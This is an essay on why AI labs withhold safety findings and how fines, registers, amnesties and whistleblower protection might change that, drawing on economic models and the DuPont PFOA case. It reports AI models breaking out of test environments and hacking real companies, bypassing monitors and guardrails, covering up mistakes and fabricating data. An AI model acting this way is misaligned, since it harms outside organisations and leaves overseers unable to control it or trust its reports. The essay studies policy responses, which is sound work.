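A fine of 3% of yearly turnover equals about 11 days' sales. If an evaluation would delay a model that brings in a quarter of the developer's sales, the fine equals the sales lost in about six weeks of delay. The six-week figure applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million, because the fine and the lost sales both rise in proportion to turnover. A developer that expects a shorter delay would lose less money by cooperating, but one that expects the evaluators to find something serious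 and keep the model off the market for half a year would lose less by refusing and paying the fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer, whatever its turnover, to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and ignoring the request is a separate offence. If the model stays off the market until the developer opens it to evaluators, refusing access no longer avoids the delay, at least in Europe. The threat of withdrawal also grows with the value of the model, without anyone having to estimate the harm. It doesn't affect a model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory.

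## Why would a lab keep a safety finding to itself, and would a fine change that?

Although a regulator can ask to see a model, other labs can't ask for a safety finding they have never heard of, and there may be many such findings.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They found three intrusions into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

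Anthropic had therefore held evidence of an intrusion for about three months without knowing it. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Claude had mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so another attacker could have got in the same way in the meantime.

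Anthropic already had the transcripts but had no reason to search them until it learned of OpenAI's incident. Just learning that the incident had happened was enough. If another lab had discovered a similar escape in March and published it, Anthropic might have checked its test environments before the first intrusion. There is no evidence that any lab made such a discovery. If one had and kept it quiet, those harmed would have included organisations that belonged to no pool and had no part in AI testing.

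Hugging Face itself detected the OpenAI intrusion, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Anthropic could have tried to keep its own incident secret but disclosed it anyway. Admitting to such an incident was probably easier by then, because a competitor had just done so.

### Reasons for silence

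The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Labs also have to consider whether someone could misuse the finding and whether competition law allows them to share it:

| Reason for silence | What the lab fears | Would disclosure harm the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims or regulators use the finding against it | No, it helps victims recover their losses |
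| Reputation | Customers leave after learning of a flaw | No, they can make a better choice |
| Competitive advantage | Rivals copy a safeguard that took a year to develop | Possibly, if labs then invest less in safeguards |
| Misuse | Attackers copy a way round the safeguards | Yes |
| Competition law | A court treats the exchange as collusion | Only if it weakens competition |

Whether a lab's silence counts as withholding depends on which losses from disclosure can excuse it. If losing customers were an excuse, a lab could justify hiding any bad news about its products. A better rule would excuse silence only when disclosure would also harm others, as it could if people can misuse the finding.

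The safety findings that outsiders most need are often embarrassing to the lab. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may be reluctant to publish stress-test results that reveal inadequate safeguards. It also notes that some disclosures could do harm. For example, competitors may speed up if a lab reveals that it is putting much more compute into its internal models.

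Fear of misuse usually justifies withholding only part of a finding. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. In July, Anthropic started its search without needing instructions for breaking out of a test environment. A lab that hides the existence of a problem therefore needs a reason other than the risk that someone will misuse the details.

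### Competition law and the Frontier Model Forum

Labs are competitors, so exchanging findings can raise suspicions of collusion. Felstead (2025) examines this risk under American law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably pass this test, including sharing incident reports and attacking each other's models to find weaknesses.

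The risk under competition law is greater if a lab reveals its prices or release dates along with the finding, or if the labs agree on what to do next. If one lab discovers a dangerous capability and several labs agree to stop training similar models, a court might treat their agreement as one to restrict output. A lab that stops on its own has made no agreement, and labs that stop because the law requires it do not break competition law.

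A lab that publishes a finding on its own has not made an agreement with anyone, so competition law is a poor excuse for not publishing. It may, however, explain why labs hesitate to exchange findings privately.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage labs from sharing findings even when sharing is lawful. In December 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, a set of conditions under which the agencies would not object. Labs can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance, much as a power plant's owner can ask New York's grid operator for a ruling.

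Neither approach prevents private lawsuits, so Felstead considers legislation the cleaner solution. Congress could extend a 1993 law that requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and lets the ventures limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The law does not protect agreements to restrict output, so Congress would need to amend it to cover joint pauses. Congress could also copy a 2015 exemption for companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. This exemption would fit safety findings best because it covers the exchange itself, without requiring a formal research venture.

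Labs still share some information despite competition law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do so through the Frontier Model Forum, under the 2025 agreement described earlier. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design evaluations. This restriction should reduce the fear that a competitor will use a finding to build a better product, although compliance would be hard to check.

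According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this has made members' models safer but gives no figures. The full agreement is not public, and an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum will enforce it. They also cannot tell whether a member that contributes nothing still receives what the others share.

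### What silence reveals

Fines would be unnecessary if everyone assumed the worst about a silent lab. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why they might, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number and cannot lie. They can therefore infer that a seller who promises at least six apples has exactly six, since one with seven would have promised seven, and that a seller who says nothing has none.

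Suppose four AI labs test their models and find expected harms of 0, 10, 20 and 30. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 15, for each. The lab with 0 does better by publishing, and customers then assume an average of 20 for the rest. The lab with 10 publishes next, followed by the lab with 20. Only the worst lab is left, and customers can infer its result from its silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion, provided that communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect that someone is withholding information.

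A lab may keep a safety finding to itself because customers often cannot tell that it has done so. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that in Dye's model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have no information.

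Suppose there are many labs, and a test is equally likely to reveal a harm of 0, 10, 20 or 30. Customers know what share of labs have tested but not which ones. An untested lab has an expected harm of 15.

| Share of labs that have tested | Harm customers expect from a silent lab | Results that labs publish |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0, 10 and 20 |
| 90% | 25.4 | 0, 10 and 20 |
| 50% | 18.3 | 0 and 10 |

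When half the labs have tested, a lab with a result of 20 stays silent because customers expect only 18.3 from a silent lab. They can't tell it apart from labs that haven't tested. As testing becomes more common, fewer silent labs are untested, so customers expect a higher result from silence, and a lab with a result of 20 publishes.

Fear of misuse also gives labs cover for staying silent, because outsiders cannot easily judge whether a finding is too dangerous to share. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both problems as a disclosure cost that only the firm knows, and that is infinite when the firm has no information. In the paper's data on companies' earnings forecasts, managers published a substantial amount of bad news, which models without varying costs would rule out. This suggests that concern for reputation alone does not always keep bad news secret,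 but labs face very different risks from companies that forecast their profits.

This theory mainly concerns what a firm knows about its own product. If a lab discovers a weakness that affects every company's models, customers can infer little from its silence about how it compares with its competitors. The lab then has less reason to publish, even though more people could benefit from the finding.

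### How a fine can discourage testing

A fine for withholding safety findings could push labs to disclose them, but it may also lead labs to test less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell show that a firm has more reason to look for risks if it can keep quiet about what it finds.

Take a test that costs 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw privately is worth 6 to the lab, while disclosing it costs the lab 10 in lost business and legal trouble. The expected value of testing is

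- 0.2 × 6 − 1 = +0.2 if the lab may stay silent
- 0.2 × (6 − 10) − 1 = −1.8 if it must disclose.

The lab tests in the first case but not in the second. A smaller fine does not solve the problem. By Becker's condition, the lab compares the cost of disclosure with the expected fine:

| Expected fine for silence | What the lab would do if it found a flaw | Expected value of testing | Does it test? |
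|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay silent | +0.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Stay silent | +0.1 | Yes |
| 5 | Stay silent | −0.8 | No |
| 12 | Disclose | −1.8 | No |

No fine for silence alone will make this lab both test and disclose. If the expected fine is below 1, the lab keeps testing in secret, and if it is above 1, the lab stops testing.

Other labs would keep testing under a strictly enforced duty to disclose, provided a private fix is worth at least 15 to them. When labs may stay silent, the threshold is 5. Suppose a fix is worth 6 to six labs and 16 to another four. Without the duty, all ten test, and on average they find and fix two flaws but share none. With the duty, only four test, and they find, fix and share an average of 0.8 flaws. The pool gains 0.8 shared findings, and users of the other six labs' models lose 1.2 fixes. The duty is worth having if each shared finding protects enough people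 elsewhere.

Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they could not identify simple conditions that determine which. They assume that every firm makes a different product, so one firm's finding is useless to another. AI models share many weaknesses, which makes the case for mandatory disclosure stronger than in their analysis.

A fine could realistically discourage testing, because a lab may have to search hard to learn of its own incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. A lab that fears a fine could leave its old records unread. In medicine, *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that a 2017 American rule on reporting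 trial results was followed by faster reporting but slower trials. That does not prove that fear of disclosure reduced testing, since companies may also have waited to learn from competitors' results.

Making labs pay for the harm their models cause would give them another reason to test. If an unfixed flaw would cost the lab an extra 10 in damages, the private fix is worth 16 instead of 6, and testing is worthwhile even with a duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result, because customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk. But a lab may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and liability for its own models gives it no reason to warn competitors about flaws in theirs.

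### Requiring the test

A regulator could require the test as well as the disclosure. In the example, the lab would lose an average of 1.8 per test. Since one test in five finds a flaw, the requirement is worthwhile overall if each shared finding saves others at least 9.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but real rules cover only a few known dangers. American bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI rule written in early 2026 might have required labs to measure their models' hacking skills without requiring anyone to check whether the models had attacked real companies during the test.

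A lab could also meet the requirement with a test that is unlikely to find anything. If a superficial test costs 0.1 and never finds a flaw, the lab loses 0.1 instead of 1.8. The regulator therefore has to set a standard for the test or let outsiders run it.

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could look for problems that no rule covers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that labs may be more willing to let in evaluators who publish nothing, but would then face no public pressure to fix the problems found. One compromise is to give the lab a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report.

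### Registering tests before they run

If labs had to list their safety tests in a public register, a lab with a bad result could no longer pass for one that hadn't run the test. If a lab registers a test in March and has published nothing by June, customers can suspect a bad result. Grossman's argument would then apply again without a fine for silence, though a regulator would still have to penalize unregistered tests.

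Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) show in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* that a compulsory register of drug trials, together with a voluntary database of results, can make every trial and its outcome public. This combination also discourages companies from running trials, because they gain less from them.

In the earlier examples, if customers treat an unpublished result as a flaw, silence hurts the lab as much as disclosure, and the value of testing falls to −1.8 again. The register also makes not testing more attractive. When half the labs have tested and customers cannot tell which, they expect a harm of 18.3 from every silent lab. With a register, they expect a harm of only 15 from a lab that has not tested.

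*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models a more extreme version of this problem. A seller who gathers evidence in public view chooses to learn nothing useful. The buyer is never worse off, and sometimes better off, if the seller gathers evidence in secret, because secrecy gives the seller an incentive to investigate. The effect on labs should be weaker, because a lab also tests to fix its model, whereas the seller uses evidence only to persuade the buyer. Still, a register works much better alongside a duty to test than on its own.

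Registration would also have to cover planned programmes of tests rather than every run. Customers would learn very little from a list of 141,006 runs, and a lab could hide a bad result among them. Registration also wouldn't reveal accidental discoveries. An entry for Anthropic's hacking tests would have led readers to expect a score, and Anthropic could have published one without mentioning that Claude had broken into real companies.

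### Protecting and rewarding those who report

A government or pool can make disclosure less costly instead of punishing silence more severely. In the testing example, a lab with a duty to disclose will still test if disclosure costs it no more than 1. Legal protection would therefore have to cut that cost from 10 to 1, which is unlikely if most of it comes from lost customers. Smaller reductions would help labs with more to gain from a fix.

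Participants in the workshop on risk modelling thought safe harbours could encourage early reports, and that without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against rules that require members to report a finding to the government once they share it with each other, because members would then share less. But keeping sharing separate from government reporting must not let a lab warn its competitors while leaving the victims of an intrusion uninformed.

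Labs should be protected when they report a flaw but remain liable for the harm it causes, because otherwise they would have less reason to prevent that harm. A rule could stop regulators from using a voluntary report as evidence for a fine while still letting victims sue for their losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting outside researchers from lawsuits and account closures if they test in good faith and disclose responsibly. Labs could promise this in their own terms without waiting for a law.

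A reward can cover costs that legal protection cannot. With a duty to disclose, the lab in the example would test if it received at least 9 for each verified finding. Without a duty, it would need at least 10 to prefer disclosure to silence. The reward could be compute credits or earlier access to other members' findings. The pool should mainly reward findings of weaknesses that affect several labs, because large rewards for flaws in a lab's own model would encourage careless development.

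Rewarding only the first lab to report would also make delay risky. If the reward is 12 and there is a 30% chance that a competitor will report the same weakness within a month, waiting a month lowers the lab's expected reward by 3.6. Labs might then rush out false alarms, so the pool could record the date of the first report but pay only after another lab has reproduced the result.

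## What do reporting laws show about punishing unreported findings?

Chemical companies in the United States have had to report dangerous findings about their products since 1977. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical has 30 days to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new evidence of a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA makes these reports public and had received about 16,500 by September 2006, according to its *Basic Information*.

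The duty to report applies long before anyone has proved a danger, and even preliminary results can be enough. Around 1990, EPA found that some companies were discounting serious health effects after weighing them against other evidence. It told companies to report a significant increase in tumours in an animal study even if they thought nobody was exposed to the chemical.

### An amnesty for old studies

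The maximum penalty for a late report was then $25,000 a day, so a study that had sat in a filing cabinet for ten years could in theory cost its owner $91 million. Companies complained that high penalties discouraged them from searching their files. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but EPA offered them a one-time amnesty, with terms that it published in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991):

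- $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans
- $6,000 for any other late study
- a limit of $1 million per company
- no further liability under section 8(e) for late reporting of those studies

Companies had three months to join and about six more to hand over their studies. A company that joined but left out a reportable study would still face the normal penalties for it. EPA said it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

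The limit on penalties mattered most to companies with many unreported studies. A company reached it after 167 animal studies and paid nothing more for any beyond that.

The amnesty is usually said to have brought in more than 10,000 studies, and several companies paid the full $1 million. If that figure is comparable with EPA's count of reports, the amnesty accounted for more than half of all the reports the agency received in almost 30 years. The figure also means that companies had left thousands of studies unreported for up to 14 years under the ordinary duty, despite its much larger penalties.

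A later case against Hewlett-Packard followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. After EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with breaking several parts of TSCA in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other sites, with total penalties for the audit capped at $600,000. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the audit produced nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would otherwise have been a million-dollar case.

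The Hewlett-Packard case also exposed a gap in the rules on export notices, where EPA's policy had often imposed no penalty. After EPA closed the gap, the chemical industry's trade association asked for a joint programme, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations. These mostly involved paperwork rather than hidden dangers, but companies came forward only after the threat of a penalty became real. EPA's *Compliance Incentives Programs* describes the same approach as deliberate policy, with lower penalties for those that disclose and a higher risk of enforcement for those that don't.

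### What an amnesty leaves behind

An amnesty removes most of the legal penalty but none of the commercial damage. Suppose the ordinary penalty for an unreported study is $1 million and the amnesty fee is $6,000. A company that discloses pays the fee and suffers any loss of business. If it stays silent, it risks the full penalty and the same loss of business if someone finds out. Disclosure is cheaper when

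fee + lost business < chance of discovery × (ordinary penalty + lost business).

| Business lost if the study comes out | Chance of discovery at which disclosure becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| $100,000 | 9.6% |
| $5 million | 83% |

The studies disclosed under an amnesty will therefore tend to be those that do little commercial damage, so a large number of disclosures does not show that they include the most important findings.

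Companies may also delay reporting if they expect another amnesty. EPA called its offer a one-time programme, but this discourages waiting only if companies believe it. A permanent reduction in penalties for prompt disclosure avoids this problem, because companies that delay lose the reduction. EPA has such a policy for environmental violations in general, and says at least 200 companies used it in the 1998 financial year to disclose possible violations at 950 sites.

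Another weakness of the 1991 programme was its drafting. EPA amended the terms repeatedly over five years. One amendment dropped penalties for older data on chemicals released into the environment, because EPA was still revising its guidance on when companies had to report. This was fair to companies that had not known what to report, but it later weakened EPA's case against DuPont.

### DuPont and PFOA

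DuPont began using the chemical PFOA to make Teflon products at a West Virginia plant in 1951. In 1981 it obtained blood samples from pregnant workers and their babies that showed PFOA passing from mother to fetus. By 1987 it also knew that drinking water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents.

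DuPont took part in the amnesty and settled its past violations under it in October 1996. It could have submitted the 1981 results for $15,000 but did not. It later argued that the results only confirmed what animal studies had shown and did not establish a substantial risk. If DuPont believed this in 1991, the amnesty gave it no reason to submit them, because a reduced penalty does not motivate a company that thinks it has done nothing wrong.

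EPA calculated that the penalty for withholding the 1981 results could in theory reach $183.8 million. A memo from December 2005, which EPA (2013) later put online, explains why it settled for far less. A judge might have decided that the silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work, in which case the agency's own policy would have cut the daily rate to one-thirtieth. A five-year time limit might also have excluded most of the period:

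| Daily rate | Period that counts | Penalty for the 1981 results |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1981–2001 | $183.8 million |
| Full | July 1999–March 2001 | $16.6 million |
| One-thirtieth | 1981–2001 | $6.1 million |
| One-thirtieth | July 1999–March 2001 | $0.6 million |

DuPont could also have argued that the time limit barred the claim altogether. The charge over drinking water was even weaker. The judge said she was having great difficulty understanding the amnesty documents, and EPA feared that it had signed away its right to any penalty.

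DuPont paid $10.25 million for eight alleged violations and promised to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, including research into whether its products break down into PFOA. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

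EPA noted that the penalty was much larger than DuPont's economic benefit from the violations, as the agency usually calculates it for reporting duties. But DuPont had far more at stake in its PFOA business. Nathaniel Rich, writing in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016, put the profit from products made with PFOA at $1 billion a year. The penalty equaled less than four days of that profit, and the theoretical maximum for almost 20 years of not reporting equaled about ten weeks.

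DuPont would have made some of that profit even if it had reported, since a report to EPA does not ban a chemical. But if an early report had reduced its PFOA profits by just 1% for two years, withholding the report would have saved DuPont more than the $10.25 million it eventually paid.

Lawsuits over the harm itself cost far more than EPA's penalty. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,500 claims by people who had drunk contaminated water. The settlement was 65 times the penalty, but it came 36 years after the blood samples.

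### Did the DuPont case make others report?

According to EPA's memo, substantial-risk reports and other voluntary submissions rose significantly after the agency filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. The memo gives no figures, and EPA had reason to stress the deterrent effect because it was defending its settlement. The publicity around PFOA may also have prompted companies to recheck their files. If the complaint was the cause, companies were reacting to the prospect of enforcement rather than the size of the penalty, because the increase began before DuPont had agreed to pay anything.

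While DuPont was negotiating with EPA, it sent the agency 41 boxes of documents on PFOA. EPA had already seen most of them, but found three rat studies that DuPont should have reported in 1997. DuPont also searched further, and from July 2006 it volunteered another 176 studies of rats that had inhaled its chemicals, according to AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, a copy of EPA's case data. EPA opened a new case over these studies. BusinessGreen's *DuPont to pay $3.3m in chemical fines* reports that the company agreed to pay $3.3 million.

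Penalizing a company that voluntarily discloses studies is defensible if the studies were late. But another company that sees the penalty might decide not to search its own files for unreported studies, especially without an amnesty. EPA could reduce the penalty for companies that come forward and still keep it above the cost of reporting on time.

### A register with an unused fine

Nobody knows what share of reportable chemical studies EPA receives, because there is no list of the studies companies have done. In medicine, by contrast, American law has since 2007 required the sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to list them in a public register and, in general, to post the results within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors up to $10,000, adjusted for inflation, for each day of delay.

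In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the register to check all 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% by the time of the check. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, even though they have more to lose from an unfavourable result. Large companies have staff to handle regulatory paperwork and many universities do not, so much of the missing information probably reflects neglect rather than deliberate concealment.

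The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and had fined nobody by then. A sponsor that reported a trial's results a year late could have been fined $3.65 million. If sponsors didn't expect to be fined, the size of the fine would have had little effect on them.

A clearer duty to report seems to have helped even without fines. Companies reported results faster after a 2017 rule spelled out which trials the law covers, though their trials also slowed down. But more than a third of results were still missing in 2020, so a register does not produce full reporting by itself. It gives a regulator a list of missing results, which EPA never had, but someone has to act on that list.

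The evidence for amnesties is stronger than for registers or large fines, because disclosures jumped within a short period. But no amnesty in these cases worked without a threat behind it. Companies that did not join the 1991 amnesty faced daily penalties, and the export disclosures came after the rules tightened. A regulator that offered AI labs an amnesty but could not punish those that stayed silent would probably receive far fewer disclosures.

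### What AI developers must report

According to CNA's September 2026 explainer, the United States has no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model before it causes concrete harm. Other laws apply to some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice of certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about safety. A bill in Congress would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

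California, New York and the EU have gone further:

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
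| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A voluntary code of practice makes the EU deadline more precise. Developers that follow it report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's reporting duty is much narrower than the one for chemicals, which requires a company that sees tumours in rats to report them even if no person has fallen ill. California's "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI lab that sees a model hack real companies during a test,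 as Anthropic did in July, might have nothing to report under this definition.

Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results are not public, and none of the incidents is known to have caused tangible harm. Many come from safety tests that encourage this behaviour, so the total is a poor measure of danger, but outsiders can't tell which incidents matter. Under a rule like the one for chemicals, the labs would have to report any that reasonably suggested a substantial risk.

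In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six cases in which its models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. It said it would report such misalignment in future, but like the other voluntary promises, this one carries no stated penalty.

California's incident reports are also confidential. The state's emergency office collects them and is due to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality should make labs more willing to report, but another lab with the same weakness may learn of it only months later, and without enough detail to fix it. The EPA lets chemical companies keep trade secrets out of the public copy of a report but publishes the rest. This approach would suit AI if the regulator also removed instructions that an attacker could use.

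### The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers

California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, says the company will assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation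 of how its practices meet regulations.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for the dangers both frameworks cover. For Astra, it published the highest cyber rating in its older framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the answer doesn't address that part of the complaint. The missing tiers don't show whether OpenAI failed to make the assessment, which would be a failure to look for a safety finding, or made it and kept the result to itself, which would be withholding one.

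The state does not appear to have acted publicly on the missing tiers. Its 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns safeguards rather than disclosure. The suit alleges that inadequate safeguards made the July attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules but then have to follow them. This makes enforcement easier, because an outsider can compare a company's promise with what it published. It also means a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. If OpenAI had never mentioned risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have made this complaint. A law that required a few minimum assessments from every company would remove the advantage of promising less.

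### How hidden findings come out

None of the agencies' routine checks uncovered DuPont's blood samples. In 1997, under the plant's waste permit, EPA requested all known toxicological information about PFOA, and DuPont replied without the 1981 blood results. EPA noticed the omission only in 2004, when it reviewed the permit records after Bilott had sent it the data. The request still gave EPA a separate charge that did not depend on whether the results showed a substantial risk. The Commission's requests to AI developers under the EU's AI Act could work in the same way.

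Litigation exposed the DuPont data because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But someone has to suffer harm and find a lawyer first, which in this case took about 20 years. Lawsuits over AI incidents may move faster when the victim is a company that can see an intrusion in its own records, but they will help little with a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

Outside reviewers can act earlier. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading public documents, and CNA reports that outside researchers have found more incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI. Reviewers with internal access can find more, as METR did when it saw examples Anthropic had left out of its public risk report. But they can judge only what the lab or its staff show them.

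Staff are usually the first to know about a safety finding. Suppose five employees know about an unreported one, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 5%, the combined chance falls to 23%. With no change in the law, a $1 million fine would then cost the lab about $230,000 on average instead of $410,000.

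A dispute at OpenAI matters for reporting laws. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

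The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A lab has good reason to stop employees from sharing customer data or a model's design, even with an evaluator it trusts. It could also use a vague rule about sensitive information to punish someone for an inconvenient finding. Whoever is right, colleagues who don't know what the rules allow may now tell METR less than OpenAI permits.

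Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides. California's law protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. An outside evaluator such as METR is none of these, so an employee who takes a concern to one may not be protected. Extending the protection to reports made to evaluators the lab has appointed would carry fairly little risk, because those evaluators have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

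### A fixed fine against a model's revenue

The largest fine in California is small even for the smallest company above the revenue threshold:

| Yearly revenue | California, $1 million | New York, $3 million | EU, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18 hours' sales | 53 hours' sales | 11 days' sales |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes' sales | 79 minutes' sales | 11 days' sales |
| $50 billion | 11 minutes' sales | 32 minutes' sales | 11 days' sales |

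Suppose reporting a finding would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would bring in $20 million a day. The developer would gain $280 million by not reporting the finding. Even if the state were certain to discover the violation, a single $1 million fine would take back less than 1% of that gain. The state would have to prove 280 separate violations to take back all of it.

The older laws avoid part of this problem by fining companies for each day they fail to report. The maximum fine reaches California's $1 million after 40 days at the $25,000 a day that applied to DuPont for most of the period, and after 100 days at the FDA's original $10,000 a day. A daily fine also gives a company that is already late a reason to report sooner, whereas a fixed fine stays the same however long the company waits. California's attorney general might argue that each day without a report is a new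 violation, but DuPont's case shows how uncertain such arguments are in court. The legislature could settle the point by writing a daily rate into the law.

The advantage of a low maximum penalty is that it is less likely to discourage labs from testing their models and searching their records. The chemical companies raised this concern in 1991, and the response to the amnesty suggests they were partly right. But EPA addressed it by cutting the penalty for companies that came forward while keeping the threat of a large one for those that stayed silent. California's maximum is $1 million whether a developer reports late or never reports, so a developer that has missed the deadline might receive leniency for coming forward but isn't promised it.

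## Do AI agents withhold from one another, and what stops them?

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A team is a small pool, because each agent may hold information that the others need. Researchers can change the rules and run the same team again, which they can't do with an electricity market.

Withholding normally benefits the withholder. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents withhold even when they gain nothing from it.

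### Sharing at no cost

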